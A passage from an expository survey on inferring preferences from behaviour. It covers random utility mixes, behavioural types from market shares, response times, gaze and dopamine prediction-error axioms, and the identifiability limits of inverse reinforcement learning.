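With nine options, the observer has to rule out more than 99.5 percent of the rankings before seeing any choices. Even a short list of rankings may leave the mix ambiguous, as the four in Fishburn's example do.

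The last column is for *single crossing*, a restriction that suits options with a natural order, such as investments ordered from riskiest to safest. It assumes that the rankings can also be ordered, say from most to least tolerant of risk, so that if someone prefers a riskier investment to a safer one, everyone more tolerant does too. The assumption allows any ranking, but only a few can occur together. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017), in *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models*, prove that the rankings and their probabilities are then unique, and give two conditions on the choices that test the assumption. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) notes that single crossing holds for common versions of expected utility in which people differ only in risk aversion.

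However, the order of the options has to come from outside the data, and it can determine the answer. In Fishburn's first population, the two rankings disagree about a and b and about c and d. If the natural order is a, b, c, d, then abcd favours the earlier option in both disagreements, so this population satisfies single crossing and the second doesn't. If the natural order is a, b, d, c, only the second population satisfies it. Two observers who assume these different orders will each find a unique mix that fits the data perfectly, but the two mixes will have no rankings in common.

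Lotteries provide more information. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices between lotteries determine a unique mix of preferences if every preference in the mix fits expected utility. Suppose people like Fishburn's choose between two lotteries, one giving an even chance of a or c and the other an even chance of b or d. In the first population, each person prefers both prizes in one lottery to their counterparts in the other. In the second, one prize is better and the other is worse, so the differences partly cancel. If the preferences are about equally strong in both populations, people in the second will need a smaller chance of some prize that everybody likes to switch lotteries than people in the first.

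Many people violate expected utility, as Allais's problem shows, so it matters how far this result extends. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, proves that the mix is still unique under *disappointment aversion*, which adds one parameter for how much weight people give to prizes worse than the lottery as a whole. Under weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight as well as a utility, the mix is unique with three prizes but may not be with four or more. Both theories are close to expected utility, and Lin concludes that neither this closeness nor having few parameters is enough to guarantee a unique mix.

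### Recovering types from market shares

All these results assume that the observer sees choices from many menus. But a firm or a government may know only the share of people who picked each option from one menu. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, ask when these shares reveal the mix of *behavioural types* in a population. A type may be a ranking, a habit or a way of paying attention.

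In the model of Kops and colleagues, p = Mπ, where p lists the observed shares, π lists the unknown share of each type, and each column of M gives one type's probabilities of picking each option. The observer knows only which entries of M are zero, for instance that vegans never choose animal products. They prove that different mixes of types produce different observed shares, except for coincidental values of the probabilities, exactly when every type can be assigned a different option that it might pick. If three types only pick from the same two options, no such assignment exists and the mix can't be recovered.

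The condition holds, for example, if everyone has the same known ranking but people differ in how many options they consider. Those who consider all the options always pick the best, those who miss one pick the best or the second best, and so on. Each type can then be assigned its own option in only one way, so there are no coincidental exceptions.

This theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it compares mixes of types while holding each type's choice probabilities fixed. Suppose type 1 always picks x, type 2 picks x or y, and 70 percent of all choices are x and 30 percent are y. If type 2 picks y half the time, 60 percent of the population are type 2. If it picks y three quarters of the time, only 40 percent are. An observer who doesn't know these probabilities can still know that the mix would be recoverable if they were known, but can't calculate it from one set of shares.

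Kops and colleagues show that three choices by each person generally determine both the mix of types and each type's choice probabilities. This holds if people keep their type, each type's three choices are statistically independent, and the types' options differ enough. Two choices per person aren't enough. The records can be anonymous, but they must show which three choices came from the same person.

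An unobserved influence on everyone's choices can hide a change in the mix. Adapting one of Kops and colleagues' examples, suppose the weather affects what four types buy:

| Type | Sunny day | Rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | w |
| 2 | y | w |
| 3 | z | x |
| 4 | z | y |

Suppose half the days are sunny, and some people of type 3 become type 4. Sales of x fall and sales of y rise. If the same number of people change from type 2 to type 1, sales of x rise and sales of y fall by the same amounts. Total sales don't change, although an observer who recorded the weather would notice the difference. If all the types buy different things in some kind of weather, such changes can cancel only by coincidence.

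### How response times help

If an agent has one underlying preference plus noise, the option it picks more than half the time may not be the one it prefers. In the common-ratio problem, different assumptions about noise led to opposite conclusions from the same frequencies. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) sets out the problem in its most general form and defines an agent as preferring x to y if x has the higher utility on average. Under this definition, choice frequencies reveal no preferences unless the observer assumes something about the shape of the noise, because the agent may pick x often by small margins and y rarely by margins large enough to give y the higher average utility.

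In their example, an agent chooses between 1 unit of money for sure and a 5 percent chance of 20. The utility of an amount m is m^α, with α drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. The agent takes the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60 percent of the time. Yet the lottery's average utility is about 0.05 higher than the sure payment's, because the lottery's advantage when α is above 1 can be much larger than its disadvantage when α is below 1.

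Response times contain information about these margins. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the agent picks the option with the higher utility at that moment and decides faster when the difference in utility is larger. They don't assume a particular formula for how speed depends on the difference, but the formula must be the same for both options.

This assumption justifies the rule from the Zurich experiment on Allais's lotteries, which requires that by every point in time the agent has chosen x at least as often as y. The number of times an agent picks x within one second equals the number of times x was ahead by more than a certain margin. So if x meets the requirement, it was ahead by any given margin at least as often as y was, and the average difference can't favour y.

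For example, suppose an agent picks x in 60 of 100 trials. Within one second it has picked x 20 times and y 10 times, within two seconds the counts are 40 and 25, and x is also ahead at every other time. The observer can infer that the agent prefers x. But if the agent instead picks y 30 times and x 5 times within the first second, y has more of the large margins, and the rule gives no answer. The rule also gives no answer in the lottery example, where the fastest choices are all for the lottery but most choices are for the sure payment. This at least keeps the observer from drawing the wrong conclusion.

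The lottery example also shows that the average difference in utility depends on how we scale utility. The example sets the utility of the sure payment to 1 on every occasion. If we instead set the utility of winning 20 to 1, the agent makes the same choices, but the average difference now favours the sure payment by about 0.05. When tastes fluctuate, the average is meaningful only if we can compare utilities between occasions, which the assumption about speed lets us do here. For a population, that assumption has to let us compare utilities between people, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge.

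There is good evidence that close decisions take longer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged which of two numbers was larger or chose between colours they had rated, as well as studies of choices involving delay and risk. The studies of delay and risk are not fully independent evidence, because the researchers estimated utilities from choices by assuming logit noise, and response times are meant to replace that kind of assumption.

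Response times also seem to help in practice. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that they helped to predict choices between earlier and later payments. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) tried to recover the average preference of 98 people from 13,793 such choices without using records of who made which choice. The response times contained information about preferences that the choices alone didn't, although the benchmark was again a set of logit estimates, one for each person.

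The rule of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recovers every preference correctly if the noise is symmetric, as in the logit model. It also does so in *drift-diffusion models*, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option. The rule still works when speed varies randomly, as long as that variation is unrelated to the options.

But some influences on speed do depend on the option. A shopper may grab a familiar brand out of habit, and an observer who uses the rule could mistake the habit for a strong preference. Response times may also include time spent reading about the options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their model can fit any choices and response times for a single pair, so one pair's data can't refute the assumption about speed. With more pairs, the inferred preferences may form a cycle, which would show that something is wrong.

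The assumption that the agent picks the better option also remains untested, because a minimiser that takes longer over close decisions would produce the same choices and response times as a maximiser with the opposite tastes.

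## Brain and gaze measurements: testing the process directly

Choices and response times show only how a decision ends and how long it takes. To learn what happens during a decision, researchers track where people look or measure their brain activity. These measurements can distinguish agents that make the same choices, but only if the observer assumes something about how the measurements relate to the decision.

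### What people look at

An eye tracker could pick out the satisficer from the three agents with the same choice function. On the menu {a, b, c}, the satisficer looks at a and stops, whereas the maximiser and the minimiser have to look at all three options. Gaze might also show whether b is good enough for the satisficer, which its choices leave open. If it takes b from {b, c} without looking at c, then b is good enough. If it looks at c first, we still don't know, because it may have taken b only because b was the last option it checked. In *Choice and Process*, Benhabib and Bisin (2008) suggest using eye or mouse tracking for this purpose, since an observer needs to know a satisficer's standards and search order to predict its choices.

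Gaze can also help explain choice reversals. The earlier agent that picks x from {x, y, z} but z from {x, z} may like z best and overlook it on the full menu, or like z least and overlook x in the pair. The first explanation fails if the agent looks at z on the full menu and still picks x, and the second fails if it looks at x in the pair and still picks z. An agent that looks at everything both times may be shortlisting, like the commuter with three routes.

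*Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* (2021) describes an experiment that collected such data. In each of 200 trials, 49 people chose a snack from a display of 9, 16, 25 or 36, with no time limit, while the researchers recorded their eye movements. Afterwards, the participants rated each snack from −3 to 3 by how much they would like to eat it.

Suppose someone takes crisps they rate 1 from a display that includes a chocolate bar they rate 3. If they never looked at the bar, they probably missed it. If they did look at it, inattention is a poor explanation, and they may have made a slip or changed their mind. In both cases, an observer who saw only the choice and assumed full attention would conclude that the person prefers crisps.

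Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention, though. People can recognise a familiar wrapper out of the corner of an eye, or look straight at something without considering it. The ratings also came after the choices, so people may have rated some snacks higher because they had picked them.

### Axioms for a brain signal

Eye movements don't show how good a person finds what they see. Neuroscientists have looked for a measure of this in brain activity, particularly in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. Early experiments suggested that dopamine measures reward. *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) recounts how Wolfram Schultz and colleagues overturned this idea in the 1990s by recording dopamine neurons in a thirsty monkey. At first the neurons fired when the monkey got fruit juice. Once the monkey had learned that a tone came before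 the juice, they fired at the tone and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dropped below its usual level.

These results led many neuroscientists to the *reward prediction error* hypothesis, which holds that dopamine responds to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. On this hypothesis, dopamine responds to the tone because the tone raises the expected reward.

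The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody can observe rewards or expectations directly. Researchers usually assume that reward is proportional to something like money or juice, calculate expectations from a model of learning, and check whether brain activity correlates with the resulting prediction errors. If the correlation is weak, either the hypothesis or the assumptions about reward and learning may be wrong. A strong correlation can also be misleading. When Caplin and Dean simulated the design of an earlier experiment, the prediction errors followed almost the same path as the rewards, so a brain area that tracked only reward would have seemed to track prediction errors.

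They therefore borrowed the method that Samuelson had used for utility. Instead of assuming what the rewards and expectations are, they asked what a signal must look like if *any* rewards and expectations are to fit it. Let δ(z, p) be the amount of dopamine released when someone receives prize z from lottery p. The hypothesis requires that

δ(z, p) = E(r(z), r(p)),

where r(z) is the reward from the prize and r(p) is the predicted reward of the lottery. The function E must increase with the reward received, decrease with the reward predicted, and take the same value whenever the two are equal. A prize that is certain must have a predicted reward equal to its actual reward.

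Any such signal satisfies three axioms:

- *coherent prize dominance*: if one prize produces a stronger signal than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery that can yield both;
- *coherent lottery dominance*: if a prize produces a stronger signal when it comes from one lottery than from another, so does every other prize that both lotteries can yield;
- *no surprise equivalence*: all prizes produce the same signal when they are certain.

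To see what the axioms rule out, imagine three brain areas that respond to winning or losing $5. The first responds to the prediction error, here the amount received minus the lottery's average payoff. The second responds to surprise, here 1 minus the probability of the outcome. The third responds only to the amount received.

| Outcome | Prediction error | Surprise | Amount received |
|---|---|---|---|
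| Win, when the chance of winning was 25% | 7.5 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Loss, when the chance of winning was 25% | −2.5 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Win, when the chance of winning was 75% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Loss, when the chance of winning was 75% | −7.5 | 0.75 | −5 |
| Certain win | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Certain loss | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The surprise signal violates coherent prize dominance because winning produces the stronger signal when the chance of winning is 25 percent, but losing produces the stronger signal when that chance is 75 percent. It also violates coherent lottery dominance. The signal for the amount received satisfies both axioms but violates no surprise equivalence, because it differs between a certain win and a certain loss. Only the prediction error satisfies all three axioms.

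The axioms compare signals only as stronger, weaker or equal, so the signal's units don't matter and the signal need not increase linearly with the error. Partly for this reason, *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (2026) uses the axioms to test bodily responses in fear conditioning.

Caplin and Dean report that with only two prizes the axioms are also sufficient, meaning that if a signal satisfies them, some rewards and expectations fit it. With more prizes, the axioms may not be sufficient. Suppose an experimenter uses three lotteries, each with a different pair of prizes from A, B and C. The signal is higher for A than for B in the first lottery, for B than for C in the second, and for C than for A in the third. No two lotteries share a pair of prizes, so the dominance axioms hold trivially, but no assignment of rewards fits the cycle. The theorem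 about IIA had the same gap when the observer saw only pairs.

### What the tests found

Caplin (2010), in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, describes a test he ran with Dean, Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge. Fourteen people took part, but the researchers dropped two who moved too much in the scanner. The prizes were winning or losing $5, and the chance of winning was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. On each trial, participants picked a lottery and then learned the outcome. The researchers measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas that dopamine neurons send signals to. The estimated average responses to the eight possible combinations of prize and lottery satisfied all three axioms.

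In 2010 Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Glimcher also found that activity in the striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens), the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula violated them, so no prediction-error model can account for it, whatever rewards and expectations are assumed. The researchers suggested that this region may respond to how salient an outcome is, much like the surprise signal in the table.

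The failure in the insula is more informative than the passes elsewhere. The researchers treated everyone's data in the accumbens test as if they came from one person, and an average can satisfy the axioms even if some individuals' signals don't. Noise also makes the axiom of no surprise equivalence easier to pass, because the axiom requires two signals to be equal and noise can hide a difference. Caplin adds that the response in the accumbens may combine two signals with different timing and strength.

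These scans measure changes in blood oxygen over seconds, whereas dopamine neurons respond within a few hundred milliseconds. A scan could therefore merge separate responses to reward and to expectation into what looks like a single prediction error, as Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015) point out in *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*.

To get faster measurements, the researchers recorded electrical activity from electrodes surgeons had implanted in the accumbens of six epilepsy patients, and could analyse the recordings from five. Each patient made 200 choices between nothing and a gamble with equal chances of a gain and a loss. In all five, activity after the outcome correlated with the prediction error, but on closer analysis, most of this activity just distinguished wins from losses. Four of the five had made choices that depended on the gambles' expected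 value, and none of these four had a signal that combined the size of the outcome with the prior expectation.

This illustrates how a correlation with prediction errors can mislead, but the sample was tiny. The electrodes recorded the combined effect of all the inputs to nearby neurons and, like the scanner, didn't measure dopamine. Stenner and colleagues note that dopamine release in rats, which researchers can measure more directly, does satisfy the criteria for a prediction error.

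Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, notes that dopamine neurons deviate from the simple hypothesis in several ways, and explains the deviations by letting prediction errors depend on beliefs about how cues and outcomes are related. *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors* (2023) recorded from electrodes in ten epilepsy patients and found that a model with separate responses to positive and negative errors fits activity in the insula better than a standard prediction error or pure salience does. Individual sites differed in which kind of error they responded to, so a scan that averages over them could make the region look as if it responds to surprise in general.

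### From a signal to a preference

When a signal satisfies the axioms, we know that *some* rewards and expectations fit it. Caplin asks whether these are rewards and beliefs in the ordinary sense, and whether they match anything else we can observe, such as behaviour. We can't tell from the axioms, because they define both quantities only by their effect on the signal.

To infer a preference, an observer has to assume that ranking the prizes by the signal gives the same order as the person's own ranking. If that were right, the observer could use the signal to distinguish the minimiser from the maximiser. But a signal might track what drives a person to act instead of what they enjoy. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine is tied to how much something is "wanted", which they distinguish from how much it is "liked". On their view, a dopamine signal might not reveal that the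 minimiser dislikes what it pursues.

Beliefs are also hard to infer, because the predicted reward r(p) combines how likely the person thinks each prize is with how rewarding it would be. To separate the two, we need a further assumption, for instance that r(p) is the probability-weighted average of the rewards. Caplin and Dean propose adding such assumptions one at a time and testing each against the signal.

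Even then, the beliefs inferred from the signal may differ from those the person reports. In an experiment on the "illusion of control", people gave higher estimates of their chances in gambles they had chosen than in identical gambles imposed on them. Their neural prediction errors showed no such difference. Their brains may have encoded a more accurate belief than the one they stated, or the signal may measure something other than belief. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty* describes a project to compare beliefs and preferences inferred from the striatum with those revealed by choices.

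Researchers can also test the axioms of choice theory on neurons. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (2026) tests continuity, which requires that if a is better than b and b is better than c, some mixture of a and c is exactly as good as b. The neurons' signals conform to the axiom, but this doesn't show that the monkey's brain operates by it, because any signal that varies smoothly enough with the chance of a reward will conform.

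### Can brain data count against an economic model?

Gul and Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that brain measurements can't be evidence for or against economic models, because the models make predictions only about choices. On this view, if someone's purchases satisfy GARP, it doesn't matter whether a brain scan finds anything that resembles utility maximisation.

Benhabib and Bisin accept that failing to find such a process in the brain is no reason to reject the standard theory, but they argue that even an economist who cares only about choices should want to know about the process, because it helps to predict new choices. One of their examples is a tourist in Britain who looks left before crossing the road. Gul and Pesendorfer would describe this as a constraint on what the tourist can do. That description fits the behaviour, but it needs a new constraint for every new mistake. A model of how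 habit and attention compete could explain many mistakes at once.

They make the same point with a simple statistical model. Suppose low prices make shoppers excited, and excitement makes them buy more. An economist who sees only purchases can estimate the total effect of prices, which is the product of these two effects. Measuring excitement as well, perhaps by heart rate, lets the economist estimate each effect separately and so predict purchases more precisely. This requires a model of how excitement arises and affects choice. Without one, they write, the measurement adds no more understanding than the observation that people buy more ice cream in hot weather. They also concede that it was hard, when they were writing, to name any process data that had fundamentally improved our understanding of choice.

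Brain data may be more useful when several models predict nearly the same choices. In *Testing models at the neural level reveals how the brain computes subjective value*, Williams, Burke and colleagues (2021) scanned people while they chose between lotteries. They compared expected utility, prospect theory and a model in which people judge a lottery by the average, spread and lopsidedness of its payoffs. The models correctly predicted 68, 74 and 72 percent of choices, respectively. All three made the same prediction in 73 percent of trials, even though the researchers had chosen the lotteries to separate them.

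Statistical comparison of the choices favoured prospect theory. The usual next step would have been to look for prospect theory's values in the brain, and Williams and colleagues would have found them in every region they examined, because the models' values were so highly correlated. Instead, they compared how well each model explained the activity in each region:

| Region | Best-fitting model | Confidence that it beats the other two |
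|---|---|---|
| Striatum | Prospect theory | 1.00 |
| Lateral intraparietal lobule | Prospect theory | 0.98 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Average, spread and lopsidedness | 0.96 |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Average, spread and lopsidedness | 0.96 |
| Insula | No clear winner | – |

So brain data can distinguish between models that choices barely separate. This is relevant to any claim that people choose *by* computing the values in prospect theory, though it doesn't refute Gul and Pesendorfer's claim about models that only summarise choices. The comparison can only find the best of the three models, and it relies on values that the researchers estimated from the choices. It also doesn't show which region's values determine the choice, so a person whose striatal activity fits prospect theory may still choose by a different rule.

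## Planning agents: separating goals from competence

A chess player who gives up a queen may have seen a forced win or blundered. If we know the player wants to win, we can judge how good the move was. If we know the player is a grandmaster, we can guess what the move was for. If we know neither, we have to work out both the player's goal and competence from the same moves.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer what an agent wants from the actions it takes over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximise it. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed working backwards from the behaviour to the reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust show that economists had independently developed very similar methods to predict how people would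 respond to new policies. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery.

The methods use these terms:

- A *state* s is the situation the agent is in, and each action a leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness.
- A *policy* π specifies what the agent does in each state, or how likely it is to take each action.
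- A *reward function* R(s, a) specifies how much the agent gains by taking action a in state s.
- A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.
- A *planner* is the rule by which the agent turns its reward function into a policy, including any mistakes it makes.

Most methods assume a planner and infer only the reward. They may assume that the agent always takes the action with the highest total discounted reward, or that it makes logit choices based on these totals.

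### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Even with a known planner, many reward functions fit the same policy. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. As with utility, the unit of the reward is arbitrary, and so is its zero point if the task never ends.

*Reward shaping* is less obvious. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

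where E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the states that the action might lead to. The agent gains Φ when it enters a state and loses it again when it leaves. After discounting, everything cancels except Φ for the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so R and R′ rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose a commuter with a discount factor of 0.9 can take the main road to work or take a river path to a café and continue from there. The second reward below is the first one shaped with Φ = 10 for the café and 0 elsewhere.

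| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, from home to work | 5 | 5 |
| River path, from home to the café | 2 | 11 |
| From the café to work | 5 | −5 |

The river route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 under the first reward and 11 − 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 under the second. So both rewards fit a commuter who always goes by the river, even though they like walking from the café to work under one reward and dislike it under the other.

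In an extreme case, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any logit planner's behaviour perfectly. It describes an agent that only wants to act as it does, yet it is a shaped version of the true reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result that a logit planner's behaviour in one environment identifies its reward only up to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general sets of states and actions.

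The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose the café closes and the river path now leads straight to work. The path is worth 2 under the first reward and 11 under the second, while the main road is still worth 5. A commuter with the first reward will switch to the main road, and one with the second will stay on the path, so watching the commuter after the closure will rule out one of the two rewards.

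Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can identify the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave an easily checked condition for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With n states and one environment, an observer can assign any total value to each state and find exactly one reward that fits the behaviour, which leaves n numbers free. With two environments there are 2n such values, but both sets must give the same reward for every action in every state. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when these equations have rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one number free.

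This requires that the agents in both environments have the same reward and plan in the assumed way. It also fails if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An agent may love sunshine, but if it can't affect the weather, that preference will never influence what it does. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases the reward can't be identified from any number of environments.

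Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action in each state, such as zero for doing nothing. This makes the reward unique, but Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the model may fit the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what happens when conditions change.

### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows an agent's entire policy but not its planner. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

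Suppose there is one state, in which an agent can go left or right, and it always goes left. Here are three possible interiors:

| Agent | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes left | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Dislikes left | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Goes left whatever it wants | Anything | Anything | Ignores the reward |

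The second agent is a version of the earlier minimiser, and we can construct one for any planner p. Define the negated planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we then negate the reward as well, the two changes cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

Since this is true in every environment, new environments don't help. Closing the café distinguishes the commuter's two possible rewards if we know how the commuter plans. But it can't distinguish a competent commuter who likes the river from a perfectly incompetent one who hates it.

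Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much this could matter to a helper acting on the agent's behalf. The helper's *regret* is how much less of the agent's true reward its policy earns than the best policy would. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

Suppose rewards can range from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret in the left–right example is 2, which the helper incurs if it goes left when left is worth −1 and right is worth 1. If it tosses a coin instead, it earns 0 on average in that case. Its expected regret is at most 1 whatever the rewards are, and no strategy can guarantee a lower maximum.

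Comparing a reward R with its negative, −R, shows why. Under R, the helper's regret is the best achievable total minus the total it earns. Under −R, its regret is the total it earns, still measured by R, minus the worst achievable total. These two regrets add up to the gap between best and worst, so at least one must be half the gap or more. Both R and −R fit the agent's behaviour, so the helper can't rule out either. This bound is for the worst case, though, and a helper with good reason to think that most people aren't minimisers can expect to do much better.

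### Does simplicity help?

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a theorem that allows any planner isn't very surprising. Scientists routinely face many hypotheses that fit their data, and they prefer the simple ones. In the case of bets, the simplest description depended on the currency in which the observer measured the prizes, but Armstrong and Mindermann find a different problem for planners and rewards.

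They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any policy π, they construct three pairs of a planner and a reward that nobody would consider sensible:

- a planner that follows π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
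- the second pair with both the planner and the reward negated.

Let (p, R) be any other pair that produces π. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

Each of the three degenerate pairs is in turn easy to construct from the policy. If D is one of them, then

K(D) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

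Together, these imply that K(D) is at most slightly larger than K(p, R), even if (p, R) is the simplest pair. Negating both parts of a sensible pair also adds very little complexity, so explaining a person's behaviour by the opposite of what they want is about as simple as explaining it by what they do want.

The size of the constants depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is one character long and the program for every other pair is millions of characters long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a function or finding the best action take short programs. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

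They prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but only conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex. One reason they give is that a sensible account has to say how large each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and among the subjects whom Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's problem. Finally, thousands of years of thought about human rationality haven't produced a simple method for inferring goals from behaviour.

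The disagreement matters most for the conjecture, because the size of a bias may already be implicit in the policy. If different people find different accounts sensible, choosing one requires information that isn't in the policy. But it doesn't follow that much information is needed, and a few bits can make a big difference. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. If the sensible pair were the simplest and a degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, the prior would favour the sensible one by about a million to one. People's behaviour presumably comes from something like goals and plans, so the shortest description of it might include them. Simplicity could therefore rule out the degenerate pairs even without the conjecture. It is less likely to rule out the negated version of the sensible pair, because adding two minus signs makes the description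 only slightly longer.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the first degenerate pair, because that pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't work either, since each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex also fails, because a degenerate explanation can use the first pair in some states and the second in others.

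### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake that behaviour alone can't supply. In probabilistic terms, how likely a policy is under a given reward depends on how likely each planner is:

P(π | R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) × P(p).

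The observer has to supply P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and that these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share some normative assumptions.

One way to supply such assumptions is to allow only planners with known human biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe work by Evans and colleagues on agents with approximately hyperbolic discounting, who give extra weight to immediate outcomes. Such a person might set an alarm for six and then turn it off to sleep longer. An observer could attribute this to the bias, but could also say that the person's goals change overnight and that turning off the alarm is right given their goals in the morning. Both descriptions fit the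 behaviour, so calling either decision a mistake is a normative assumption.

Another way is to study the agent where its goal is already known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes servers want only to win the game. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on what the servers might believe, the researchers could infer how the servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. An observer could similarly learn someone's planner from tasks with known goals and then use it to infer their goals elsewhere. This works only if the person plans the same way in both settings, and someone who is careful at chess may be careless with money. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps.

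An observer may also be able to look at how the agent reaches its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob bets as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. The two rewards are exact opposites, and Alice is rational in both cases.

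If we could see that Alice's decision procedure uses the cards to estimate her chance of winning and calls when that chance is high, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with helpful labels. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards. That would convince most people, but only because they already assume that she isn't trying to do the opposite of what she wants.

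Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. If a misleading advertisement makes someone buy a product, an observer who assumes that people always choose what they want will conclude that the person wanted it. An observer who allows that the advertisement may have overridden the person's judgement can conclude that the purchase didn't serve the person's goals, which stayed the same. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts can fit everything the person does, whether or not they see the advertisement.

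### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. A good fit to behaviour is only weak evidence that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some probability fits a standard noisy planner with some reward. If the agent plans differently, inference that assumes this planner still produces a definite reward, but it need not be the agent's. Data from a second environment can expose the error, because there may be no single reward that fits both.

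In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the observer's model of the agent are harmless. Suppose the observer assumes logit choice and only needs a reward with the right optimal policies. The inference then succeeds for any agent that has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often, even if its choice probabilities don't follow the logit formula. If the observer still assumes logit choice but needs a reward that ranks all policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong noise scale. No error is harmless if the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally.

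They also found that none of the standard planners is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment. At the time, they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, but they proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can give a reward that is far from correct.

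The commuter example shows how this can happen if we shape the first reward again, now with Φ = −1,000 for the café. The river path then has a reward of −898, and the walk from the café to work has a reward of 1,005. With a discount factor of 0.9, the river route is still worth 6.5, so a commuter with the new reward behaves exactly like one with the original. An observer who thinks their discount factor is 0.89 will therefore infer the same reward for both. But at 0.89, the river route is worth 6.45 under the original reward and −3.55 under the new one, so the observer should recommend the river to the first commuter and the main road to the second. Any single reward the observer infers will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

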